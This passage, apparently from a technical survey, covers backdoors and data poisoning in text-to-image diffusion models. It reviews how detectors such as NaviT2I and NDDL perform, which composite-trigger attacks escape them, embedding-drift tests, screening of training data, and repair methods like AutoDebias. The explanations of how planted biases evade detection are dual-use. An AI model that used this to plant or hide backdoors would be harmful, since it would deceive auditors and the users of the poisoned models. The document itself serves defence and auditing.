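Suppose the predicted step differs from the actual step by at most η for a clean prompt, and the backdoor shifts the actual step by a distance δ. The prediction error for a triggered prompt is then at least δ − η. If δ is more than twice η, the clean and triggered errors can't overlap.

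On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL's AUC was between 0.970 and 0.992 for all five attacks. The attacks include MasqLoRA, the adapter attack from *When LoRA Betrays*, and STEBA, which plants backdoors using less computation. NDDL also locates the trigger by replacing each word with fillers such as "the" and checking which replacements lower the error. For MasqLoRA's two-word trigger, it identified both words in 98.5% of cases. After a detection, an auditor could use this to find a specific word pair to test.

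NDDL might never flag a composite-trigger bias, however. The unaltered Stable Diffusion 2 also draws some dark-skinned doctors reading, and it does so through normal runs. The altered model may just produce this kind of run more often. In that case no step deviates from the normal course, δ is close to zero, and the prediction error remains low. This seems to be a more basic obstacle than a badly chosen threshold, because NDDL tests whether a run is normal, while the fault lies in how often the model produces one normal run rather than another.

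The detectors also rely on different steps. NaviT2I uses the first step and SET the first five, whereas NDDL did best on steps 16 to 30 of 50 and worst on the first 15. The middle steps may be better for detecting a planted skin colour or red tie, since Yamamoto and colleagues found that information about clothing, hair and colour became much easier to read as the run went on. They studied a newer model, so this is only a rough guide.

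### Reading the published scores

The table lists the attacks in each paper and the one on which the detector did worst. The "Personalization" attack replaces an existing object with a new one, using the methods for teaching a model new objects.

| Detector | Attacks tested | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield (Wang and colleagues) | Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion | VillanDiffusion, F1 86.9% |
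| NaviT2I (Zhai, Li and colleagues) | Rickrolling, BadT2I, VillanDiffusion, Personalization, EvilEdit | EvilEdit, AUC 0.855 |
| GrainPS (Xu and colleagues) | Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, Personalization, EvilEdit | EvilEdit, F1 86.9% |
| SET (Li, Li and colleagues) | Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I, EvilEdit, a sentence structure | EvilEdit, AUC 0.834 |
| NDDL (Li, Liu and colleagues) | BadT2I, EvilEdit, MasqLoRA, Rickrolling, STEBA | STEBA, AUC 0.970 |

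In three of the five papers, detectors do worst on EvilEdit, whose trigger is a pair of ordinary words. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that such triggers leave a weaker trace. EvilEdit also replaces the whole object, which should be easier to detect than a change to a feature the prompt didn't specify.

Scores for the same detector and attack vary so much between papers that they can't support a ranking. These are the AUCs for EvilEdit:

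| Who ran the test | T2IShield | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai, Li and colleagues | 0.578 | 0.855 |
| Li, Li and colleagues | 0.450 | 0.708 |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | 0.858 | 0.955 |

The first two teams used photo captions and Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the third used real users' prompts and version 1.5. This might explain some of the differences in their results, as might the first team's decision to keep only prompts on which the attack worked. But T2IShield's results range from worse than guessing to fairly good, and in each paper the team's own detector has the best average. Before relying on a detector, an auditor should test it on a deliberately altered copy of the model being audited.

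Scores fall further when the trigger is a sentence structure rather than a particular word. Li, Li and colleagues tested detectors on an attack of this kind by Zhang and colleagues. T2IShield and NaviT2I, both nearly perfect on some of the easier attacks, did about as well as guessing or worse. SET still ranked most triggered prompts above clean ones, but its automatic threshold classified only about 65% of prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

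None of the five papers tested a trigger defined by its meaning, such as the whole scenes Chen and colleagues used. Zhai, Li and colleagues tried to plant a trigger based on writing style, but the backdoor worked only 28.5% of the time, so they had no successful attack to detect. They suggest that the denoiser may not represent features like style well enough to respond to them. The sentence-structure attack avoids that limit by altering the text encoder.

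### A trace that needs no trigger

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found that attacks on the text encoder also damage the model's response to prompts without the trigger. In one experiment, they planted a Rickrolling backdoor that turns pictures black and white when the prompt contains a certain character. Afterwards, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", without that character, produced a colour picture.

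They measured the damage by giving the same prompt x to the clean and the altered encoder and comparing the embeddings:

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_altered(x)).

The test of the black-and-white backdoor used 120 prompts that asked for that style in various words, such as "grayscale photo", and 120 controls with neutral words like "photo". None of the 240 prompts contained the trigger. The average drift was 9.4 times as large for the style prompts as for the controls. The ratio was 3.2 for a backdoor aimed at blurry pictures and 1.5 for one aimed at dogs.

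The attacker's training has two goals, which together explain the pattern. It pulls triggered prompts towards the target, and it holds ordinary prompts in place. The target itself barely moves, but the space around it has to bend. If Δf is the shift in the embedding, x₀ the target prompt and u a small change in wording, then

Δf(x₀ + u) ≈ Δf(x₀) + Ju,

where J describes how quickly the shift varies from one wording to the next. Chen and Zhu found that this variation was unusually large near the target and concentrated in a few directions. Styles probably suffer more than objects because so many different prompts share the same stylistic direction.

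The damage appeared less consistently in the images. Text-image alignment fell significantly more for black-and-white prompts than for the controls, by up to a third, but there was no significant difference for dog prompts (p = 0.83). Earlier tests missed the problem because they averaged over general prompts, few of which mention the target.

For B², it matters whether poisoned training data leaves the same trace. Chen and Zhu found that it can in their one relevant experiment, which used an attack called Nightshade. After they fine-tuned a model on 100 pictures of pets with misleading captions, trigger-free prompts about the target animal again drifted more than the controls.

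It is less certain whether this carries over to B². Nightshade's captions are wrong, so training has to change the meaning of a word, whereas B²'s captions are accurate. The text encoder also drifts only if fine-tuning changes it, and Naseh and colleagues don't say whether theirs did. If the encoder stayed frozen, the drift is zero for every prompt. Chen and Zhu leave attacks on the denoiser to future work. They also found that an attack that trains only one token's embedding had almost no effect on the images from trigger-free prompts.

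The test still takes little enough compute to be worth running on any model whose encoder differs from the public release. It needs a clean encoder but no pictures, so an auditor could measure the drift for thousands of concepts, including skin colours, ages, hats, brands and wall colours. A concept with unusually high drift might be the planted feature. The auditor would still have to find the trigger words, but could ask the vision-language model one question per picture instead of fifty.

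High drift alone doesn't prove an attack, since a company that fine-tuned the encoder on its house style would presumably also distort the space around that style. Chen and Zhu compared their results with harmless fine-tuning, but only on general prompts, so it's unclear how often such fine-tuning would cause a false alarm. A ratio as low as 1.5, the figure for dogs, would also be hard to pick out from a list of thousands.

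### Clustering when the words are known

Naseh and colleagues tried one internal test on B² itself, for a defender who already knows the trigger words and wants to confirm the bias. For each of two biases, they wrote 100 prompts with both trigger words and 100 with only the noun. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the compressed images that the model produces just before decoding into two clusters by similarity.

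For the doctor bias, 70.2% of the prompts with both words fell into one cluster in the altered model, compared with 58.7% in the clean model. For Einstein's top hat, the shares were 53.8% and 37.9%. If each of the 100 prompts counts once, the 11.5-point gap for doctors has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it could be due to chance. In the altered Einstein model, the two clusters together contain only 70.7% of the prompts, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the rest.

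Even a clear result would only confirm an existing suspicion, because the auditor has to supply the word pair. The auditor also needs a clean model for comparison, since the 70.2% is hard to interpret without the clean model's 58.7%. The clusters don't identify the planted feature, because the algorithm can separate images by pose, background or anything else that varies. Once the pair is known, tallying skin colour in about a dozen finished pictures per model is far more convincing.

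### Choosing a tool by level of access

None of these tools works for someone who can only send prompts and receive pictures. That auditor has to rely on comparing outputs.

An auditor who has the weights but no reference model can reasonably start with NaviT2I, which is fast and needs only some clean prompts. The auditor can then run NDDL on the most suspicious prompts to see which words may be responsible. Both tools also work on Stable Diffusion 3.5, while T2IShield doesn't because it depends on the older attention maps. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, NaviT2I's AUC for Rickrolling was 0.999 when the trigger replaced the whole picture but 0.828 when it changed only an attribute, which is closer to a planted bias. NDDL scored 0.927 on Rickrolling with the same model. These tools are worth running to check for strange characters and replaced objects, but a clean result is very weak evidence against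 a composite trigger.

An auditor who has both the model's weights and a trusted reference model should start with the text encoder. If its weights differ from the reference's, the drift test can suggest features to look for. If they are identical, there is no drift to measure, and the auditor's time is better spent comparing the images the two models generate for likely trigger word pairs.

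## Preventing the attack, removing a bias and testing the repair

Poisoned samples are much easier to deal with before training than afterwards because the developer can delete them, but identifying them is hard.

### Records of data and weights

For each training picture, a developer can store the source address, the collection date, the caption and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. If a public dataset listed hashes, anyone who downloaded it later could reject pictures that had changed. This would stop an attacker who buys an expired domain and supplies new pictures under the old captions. It would also reject harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures, and it wouldn't stop someone who posts new pictures with accurate captions, because those files match their hashes from the start. The source and date are more useful in that case, because if an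 auditor later finds a few poisoned samples, the developer can check what else came from the same places at about the same time.

The equivalent record for weights lists a hash of every file, the name of the base model, the data used for each round of fine-tuning, and any adapters merged into the model. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher released, and the publisher may have planted the bias. Such records are useful mainly because the developer keeps the earlier versions, any of which could serve as a reference model for auditing a later one.

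### Screening for features the captions leave out

The usual alignment filter compares each picture with its caption, so it accepts B² samples, whose captions are accurate but incomplete. Inspecting samples one at a time doesn't work well either. Jang and colleagues showed people 25 pictures with the same logo blended into each, alongside 25 originals, and asked whether each picture was suitable for training. The reviewers rarely noticed the manipulation, although they easily spotted logos pasted in at random. GPT-4o rejected slightly more of the blended pictures than people did, but it rejected the originals about as often. A B² picture, such as one of a dark-skinned doctor, should be even harder to reject because nothing is wrong with it.

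A screen for this kind of poison would have to compare many samples at once. A vision-language model could write a new description of each picture, and software could remove from that description everything the original caption mentions. For each word pair and each remaining feature, the developer would then run the interaction test on the training data, replacing the model's bias rate with the share of pictures that show the feature.

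The signal could be strong. With 400 poisoned samples added to LAION-400M, a random sample of 100 pictures captioned with both "doctor" and "reading" would contain about 35 dark-skinned doctors instead of two or three. A developer could therefore check 5,000 word pairs by describing at most 500,000 pictures, plus some for each single word. The clean samples that B² uses to limit leakage would also help the screen, because the pair stands out more when the shares for the single words stay normal.

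Nobody appears to have tested such a screen on composite-trigger poison, but researchers have used similar methods for other purposes. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) has a model caption generated pictures without guidance, removes common words such as "the", and counts the rest to reveal biases without a list of categories. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) groups the words in long machine-written captions into topics. It found many outdoor scenes in one dataset and many white backgrounds in another. Neither method checks pairs of words in the original captions, as a screen for composite triggers would need to do.

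The screen would also flag many harmless clusters. For example, pictures captioned with "player" and "ice" probably contain far more hockey sticks than either word alone would predict. A developer would have to check the list by hand, perhaps starting with the pairs whose share differs most from their share in an older dataset.

The machine captions could introduce errors. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (2024) found that longer, enriched captions worsen gender bias and describe more things that aren't in the picture. If the captioning model assumes that doctors are men, the screen may report a cluster that exists only in the captions. The paper also notes that captions mention gender more often than other attributes, so a free description could easily leave out skin colour. Asking directly about skin colour, age and clothing would be safer.

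A developer who finds a suspicious cluster can delete the samples or add the missing feature to their captions. Adding the feature should weaken the attack, because B² depends on the captions omitting it. If the caption says "a dark-skinned doctor reading", the model can predict the picture without making dark skin the default. This fix is also untested, but some developers may already apply it unintentionally when they replace short web captions with detailed machine-written ones.

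### Further training on clean pictures

Naseh and colleagues tried to remove the doctor bias and Einstein's top hat from poisoned models by training them further on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 clean pictures. The bias rate fell as the number of clean pictures grew, but even after 50,000 it was higher than in a model that had never been poisoned. They plot the results as curves without giving exact rates.

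The bias may persist because the trigger rarely appears in general training data. If the clean captions resembled those in LAION-400M, a set of 50,000 would include, on average, about 0.1 captions containing both "doctor" and "reading". The model would train on almost no ordinary images of a doctor reading, and the bias would fade only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

Training on examples that contain the trigger should therefore work better, and a study of another attack offers some evidence for this. In *Sealing The Backdoor*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025) planted two BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. One pasted a patch into the corner of the picture and the other turned the picture black and white. Fine-tuning on clean pictures whose captions contained the trigger stopped the patch in 97% of test prompts and the black-and-white style in 81%.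 The researchers consider this impractical because a defender seldom has the original pictures. That seems less of an obstacle for B², since any trusted generator can draw doctors reading, but the new pictures would carry that generator's own biases.

### Erasing or rebalancing a named concept

Concept erasure trains a model to stop drawing something. The version that Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tested compares the model's predictions with and without the concept in the prompt, then trains the model to move away from the difference. It did poorly against their backdoors, stopping the patch in 20% of cases and the style in 59%. It also blurred the pictures when used against the patch, and longer training made the patch result worse. Wang and colleagues had more success with this family of methods, using concept editing to disable 99% of the poisoned samples after T2IShield located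 the triggers.

Those triggers had no useful meaning, so a defender could neutralise them without losing anything. In B², users have legitimate reasons to request each trigger word and usually the planted feature too. Erasing "reading" would damage every picture of a reader. Erasing "dark skin" would remove dark-skinned people from prompts that have nothing to do with doctors, which is far worse than the original attack. The defender also has to know the bias before trying to erase it, as Naseh and colleagues point out.

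Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues got their best results by using the poisoned model as its own teacher. The model receives the same prompt with and without the trigger, and training brings the two noise predictions and the two sets of attention maps closer together. This stopped the patch in all 100 test prompts and the style in 93. With no failures in 100 prompts, the true failure rate for the patch could still be about 3%. The method still worked when the defender knew only one word of a two-word trigger, with success rates of 95% and 99%.

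The method can't be applied directly to B², because "a doctor reading" has no trigger-free version with the same meaning. If the teacher received "a doctor", the student would learn to ignore the word "reading". With a reference model as the teacher, both models could receive the full prompt, and training could minimise

‖ε̂_repaired(zₜ, t, "a doctor reading") − ε̂_reference(zₜ, t, "a doctor reading")‖².

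This would be worth doing only if the suspect model had been fine-tuned for something useful that the reference model lacks. Otherwise the developer could use the reference model. Nobody has reported trying it on a composite trigger.

Other methods try to rebalance a concept instead of removing it. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the cross-attention matrices that turn text into keys and values, and can adjust those edits to move a feature's rate towards a chosen level. InterpretDiffusion leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a direction for each concept, such as "female", which the user can apply at an adjustable strength. Both require someone to name the concepts first. If the trigger combines "doctor" with "reading", a correction for "doctor" would also affect images of doctors who aren't reading, although their bias rate may have been nearly normal.

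Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas (2026), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, avoid the naming problem with a method that works during image generation. They designed it for stereotypes learned from web data, and it suits only models with the older type of denoiser. Even if it reduced a planted bias, the backdoor would stay in the weights, and the bias would return for anyone who ran the model without the correction.

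### How AutoDebias repairs a model

The repair stage of AutoDebias starts from the table its detector produces. Each row contains a prompt, a suspected bias and up to two counter-features. If the suspected bias is that presidents are bald, a counter-feature might be "full hair" or "a person with gray hair".

In every third training step, the model generates several pictures from the listed prompts. A version of CLIP then measures how well each picture matches the bias and the counter-features. If sⱼ is the similarity to feature j, the loss is

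L_align = −Σⱼ wⱼ [yⱼ log σ(κsⱼ) + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − σ(κsⱼ))],

where σ converts a score into a number between 0 and 1, κ is a scaling constant, and yⱼ is 0 for the bias and 1 for a counter-feature. The weight wⱼ is larger when the detector was more confident. The loss falls as pictures look less like the bias and more like the counter-features. To save computing, the method works from the estimate of the finished picture at a single denoising step instead of tracing the whole run.

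A second term limits how far the model can move:

L_total = αL_align + β‖ε̂_new − ε̂_old‖².

Here ε̂_old is the noise prediction of the model before the repair, and α and β balance the two goals. The remaining training steps use ordinary pictures and captions from LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, to maintain general quality. The defender starts from the poisoned model, so the second term presumably helps preserve any backdoor the detector missed.

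The whole repair takes 500 training steps on a single high-end graphics processor, so a small organisation could afford it.

Cai and colleagues tested it on 17 planted biases and had three vision-language models judge the results. They compared it with UCE, InterpretDiffusion and a simple method that only penalises CLIP similarity to the bias. These are the average bias rates in per cent:

| Model | Qwen-2.5-VL | LLaMA-3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
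|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 87 | 89 | 90 |
| InterpretDiffusion | 63 | 36 | 42 |
| UCE | 59 | 32 | 40 |
| CLIP penalty only | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| AutoDebias | 12 | 16 | 20 |

The averages here are calculated from the rates for the individual biases. Cai and colleagues report higher averages for the CLIP penalty, between 24% and 28%, which don't match their own individual rates and make AutoDebias's lead look larger. With Gemini as the judge, the full AutoDebias method beats the CLIP penalty by only about five percentage points.

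The rates for UCE and InterpretDiffusion are hard to interpret. After UCE, the measured rate of the planted race bias was 95.0% with Qwen as the judge, 96.7% with LLaMA and 1.7% with Gemini. For gender, the three rates were 55%, 0% and 95%. Before the repair, the same judges' rates for these biases were within about six points of each other, so ordinary labelling errors seem unlikely to explain the gaps. There may have been a problem with the questions or the pictures. Until someone repeats the comparison, it is weak evidence that either method fails on planted biases.

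AutoDebias's own results vary a lot between biases. After the repair, all three judges found the bald head in 6.7% of pictures, while the fedora remained in 40% to 60% and the cowboy hat in 40% to 49%. Some of the fedoras might have appeared without the attack, because the trigger was a walking detective. Many of the rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 pictures per bias. If so, even a measured rate of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

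The repair also depends on the detector's threshold. Cai and colleagues report that 20.4% of pictures were still biased at a threshold of 0.3, compared with 62.1% at 0.6, because the higher threshold left many biases out of the table. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduced the rate only slightly, to 18.2%, and cut the pictures' aesthetic score from 0.656 to 0.584.

Lowering the setting from 0.6 to 0.3 led the tool to make far more changes but reduced the aesthetic score by only 0.006. It's less clear whether the ordinary training steps helped. Cai and colleagues write in the text that leaving them out raised the bias rate to 27.9% and reduced quality, but their table shows a rate of 20.9% and a slightly better aesthetic score. The choice of CLIP model made a clearer difference, as two standard versions left bias rates of 32% and 33%.

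The only evidence that the repair can remove several biases at once is a single set of example pictures. Cai and colleagues planted baldness and a red tie in the same model and report that the repair removed both, but they give no rates. Both features belonged to one backdoor, triggered by one word pair. Separate backdoors with different word pairs would be a harder test, because the detector would have to find each pair.

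### Whether the repair restores the original model

Cai and colleagues define their goal as a bias close to zero, meaning that each feature appears as often as it ideally would. But the loss is lowest when the model never draws the planted feature, and it contains no term for how often the unaltered model drew it.

The difference is small for a top hat on Einstein, because the unaltered model drew one in only 6.9% of pictures, but it matters a great deal for demographic features. One of the 17 models had a planted bias towards female nurses. After the repair, 8% to 10% of its pictures showed the bias, so if the judges are right, about nine in ten nurses were now men. The unaltered Stable Diffusion 2 almost certainly didn't draw nurses that way. Two of the judges found no elderly professors at all after the repair of the model biased towards them.

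The result for dark-skinned doctors depends on the judge. The rate was 6.7% with Qwen, 20.0% with LLaMA and 43.3% with Gemini. In the B² experiments, the unaltered model's rate was 18.2%, so the repair may have overcorrected, worked almost perfectly or left the rate at more than twice the unaltered model's. Cai and colleagues don't report the unaltered model's rates, which are needed to settle this.

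The counter-features can also introduce a new skew. If the table lists "a person with gray hair" as the alternative to baldness, the model may start to draw older presidents. Because each bias has at most two alternatives, the repaired pictures could cluster around them, while the original model drew a wider range. A repair designed to match the reference model's rate would avoid most of these problems.

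### Testing the repair

An auditor should run the same prompts through the repaired model and a reference model. The prompts should be new, because a model can learn to behave normally on the ones used in the repair. The table lists the groups of prompts to include, using the doctor bias as an example.

| Prompts | Example | Result of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both trigger words | "a doctor reading on a train" | Same bias rate as the reference, neither higher nor lower |
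| One trigger word | "a doctor on a train", "a teacher reading" | Same bias rate as the reference |
| Paraphrases | "a physician studying a chart" | Same bias rate as the reference |
| The feature on request | "a dark-skinned doctor reading" | The feature appears as reliably as in the reference |
| Unrelated subjects | "a bridge in the rain" | Similar image quality and text-image alignment |

Paraphrases matter because a backdoor can extend beyond its exact words, as when BadT2I produced kittens for "puppy". Neither B² nor AutoDebias has a reported test on paraphrases. Chen and colleagues' prompts are a good model for such a test, although they used them to study how specific a trigger was. Their prompts included reworded scenes, incomplete scenes, and scenes with a similar or unrelated meaning.

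Auditors can easily forget to test prompts that explicitly request the feature. A model that can no longer draw top hats or dark-skinned people would pass every test that checks whether they appear unrequested. For a demographic feature, the auditor should also request the alternatives, such as a light-skinned doctor reading.

#### How many pictures the test needs

Testing a repair takes far more pictures than finding the bias did. A dozen from each model are enough to detect the doctor bias, but finding no difference in a dozen pictures doesn't show that the models are the same. The auditor has to choose a margin and show that the difference is smaller than that. Suppose both models draw doctors with dark skin 18.2% of the time. Showing that their rates differ by less than ten percentage points, with 80% power at the 5% level, takes about 260 pictures from each model. A margin of five points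 takes about 1,000. Overcorrection is easier to detect. If the repaired model never draws a dark-skinned doctor, about 40 pictures from each model should be enough to show it.

The auditor should choose the judge as carefully as the sample size. *RAIGen* (2026), a method for finding features that a model rarely draws, puts each question to two vision-language models and takes a majority vote. This makes the result less dependent on one model's quirks, but with only two judges, a majority presumably requires a yes from both. For the repaired doctor model, such a joint rate couldn't exceed Qwen's 6.7%, which would hide Gemini's 43.3%. It's better to report each judge's rate separately and have people label a few hundred of the pictures. The auditor should also avoid judging the repair with the same CLIP model that guided it, because the training may have changed the score without changing much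 that a person would see.

#### How a failed repair can pass

The bias rate can fall even when the bias remains. For example, a damaged model may often draw an empty room instead of a doctor, so the auditor should again count only the pictures that show a person. Reporting how many don't show one is a useful check on quality.

The repair may also replace the planted feature with another one. For example, a president who no longer appears in a red tie might always appear in a blue one, and a question about red ties wouldn't detect this. The auditor should therefore repeat the open question from the original search, asking how the repaired pictures differ from the reference pictures.

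A repair can also remove one backdoor completely and leave others in place, so auditors should keep searching for other trigger pairs afterward. The search should include prompts from outside their own lists, such as those generated by a search method like BGPS.

Without a reference model, the auditor can still test requests for the feature, compare related prompts and look for new oddities. But the auditor can't tell whether a rate of 20% is the original one, so the repair report should call that rate a chosen target.

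### When to replace the model

If a trusted earlier version of the model exists, going back to it is usually better than repairing the current one. This removes every backdoor planted since then, including those nobody has found, and the developer doesn't have to prove that hundreds of separate defaults are back to normal. It also removes any useful fine-tuning, but if the data for that fine-tuning still exists, the developer can screen it and train again from the trusted version.

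A poisoned adapter is even easier to remove, because the developer can stop loading it. If someone has merged it into the base weights W, the model's weights are W + BA, so anyone with the adapter file can subtract BA and recover W almost exactly, provided nobody trained the model further after the merge.

Repair makes more sense when there is no trusted version and training a new model would be too expensive, or when the model has to stay in use while the developer prepares a replacement. As a stopgap, a service could also rewrite any prompt that contains the word pair to state the affected feature, choosing its value at random in the proportions the reference model produces. AlDahoul and colleagues' system does something similar for race and gender. The rewritten prompts need testing too, because Dai and colleagues found that explicit requests don't always override a model's default.

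An offline copy of the altered model is worth keeping, whichever option the developer chooses. Investigators may need it to work out who had access, and auditors could use it to check whether their detectors would have found the bias.
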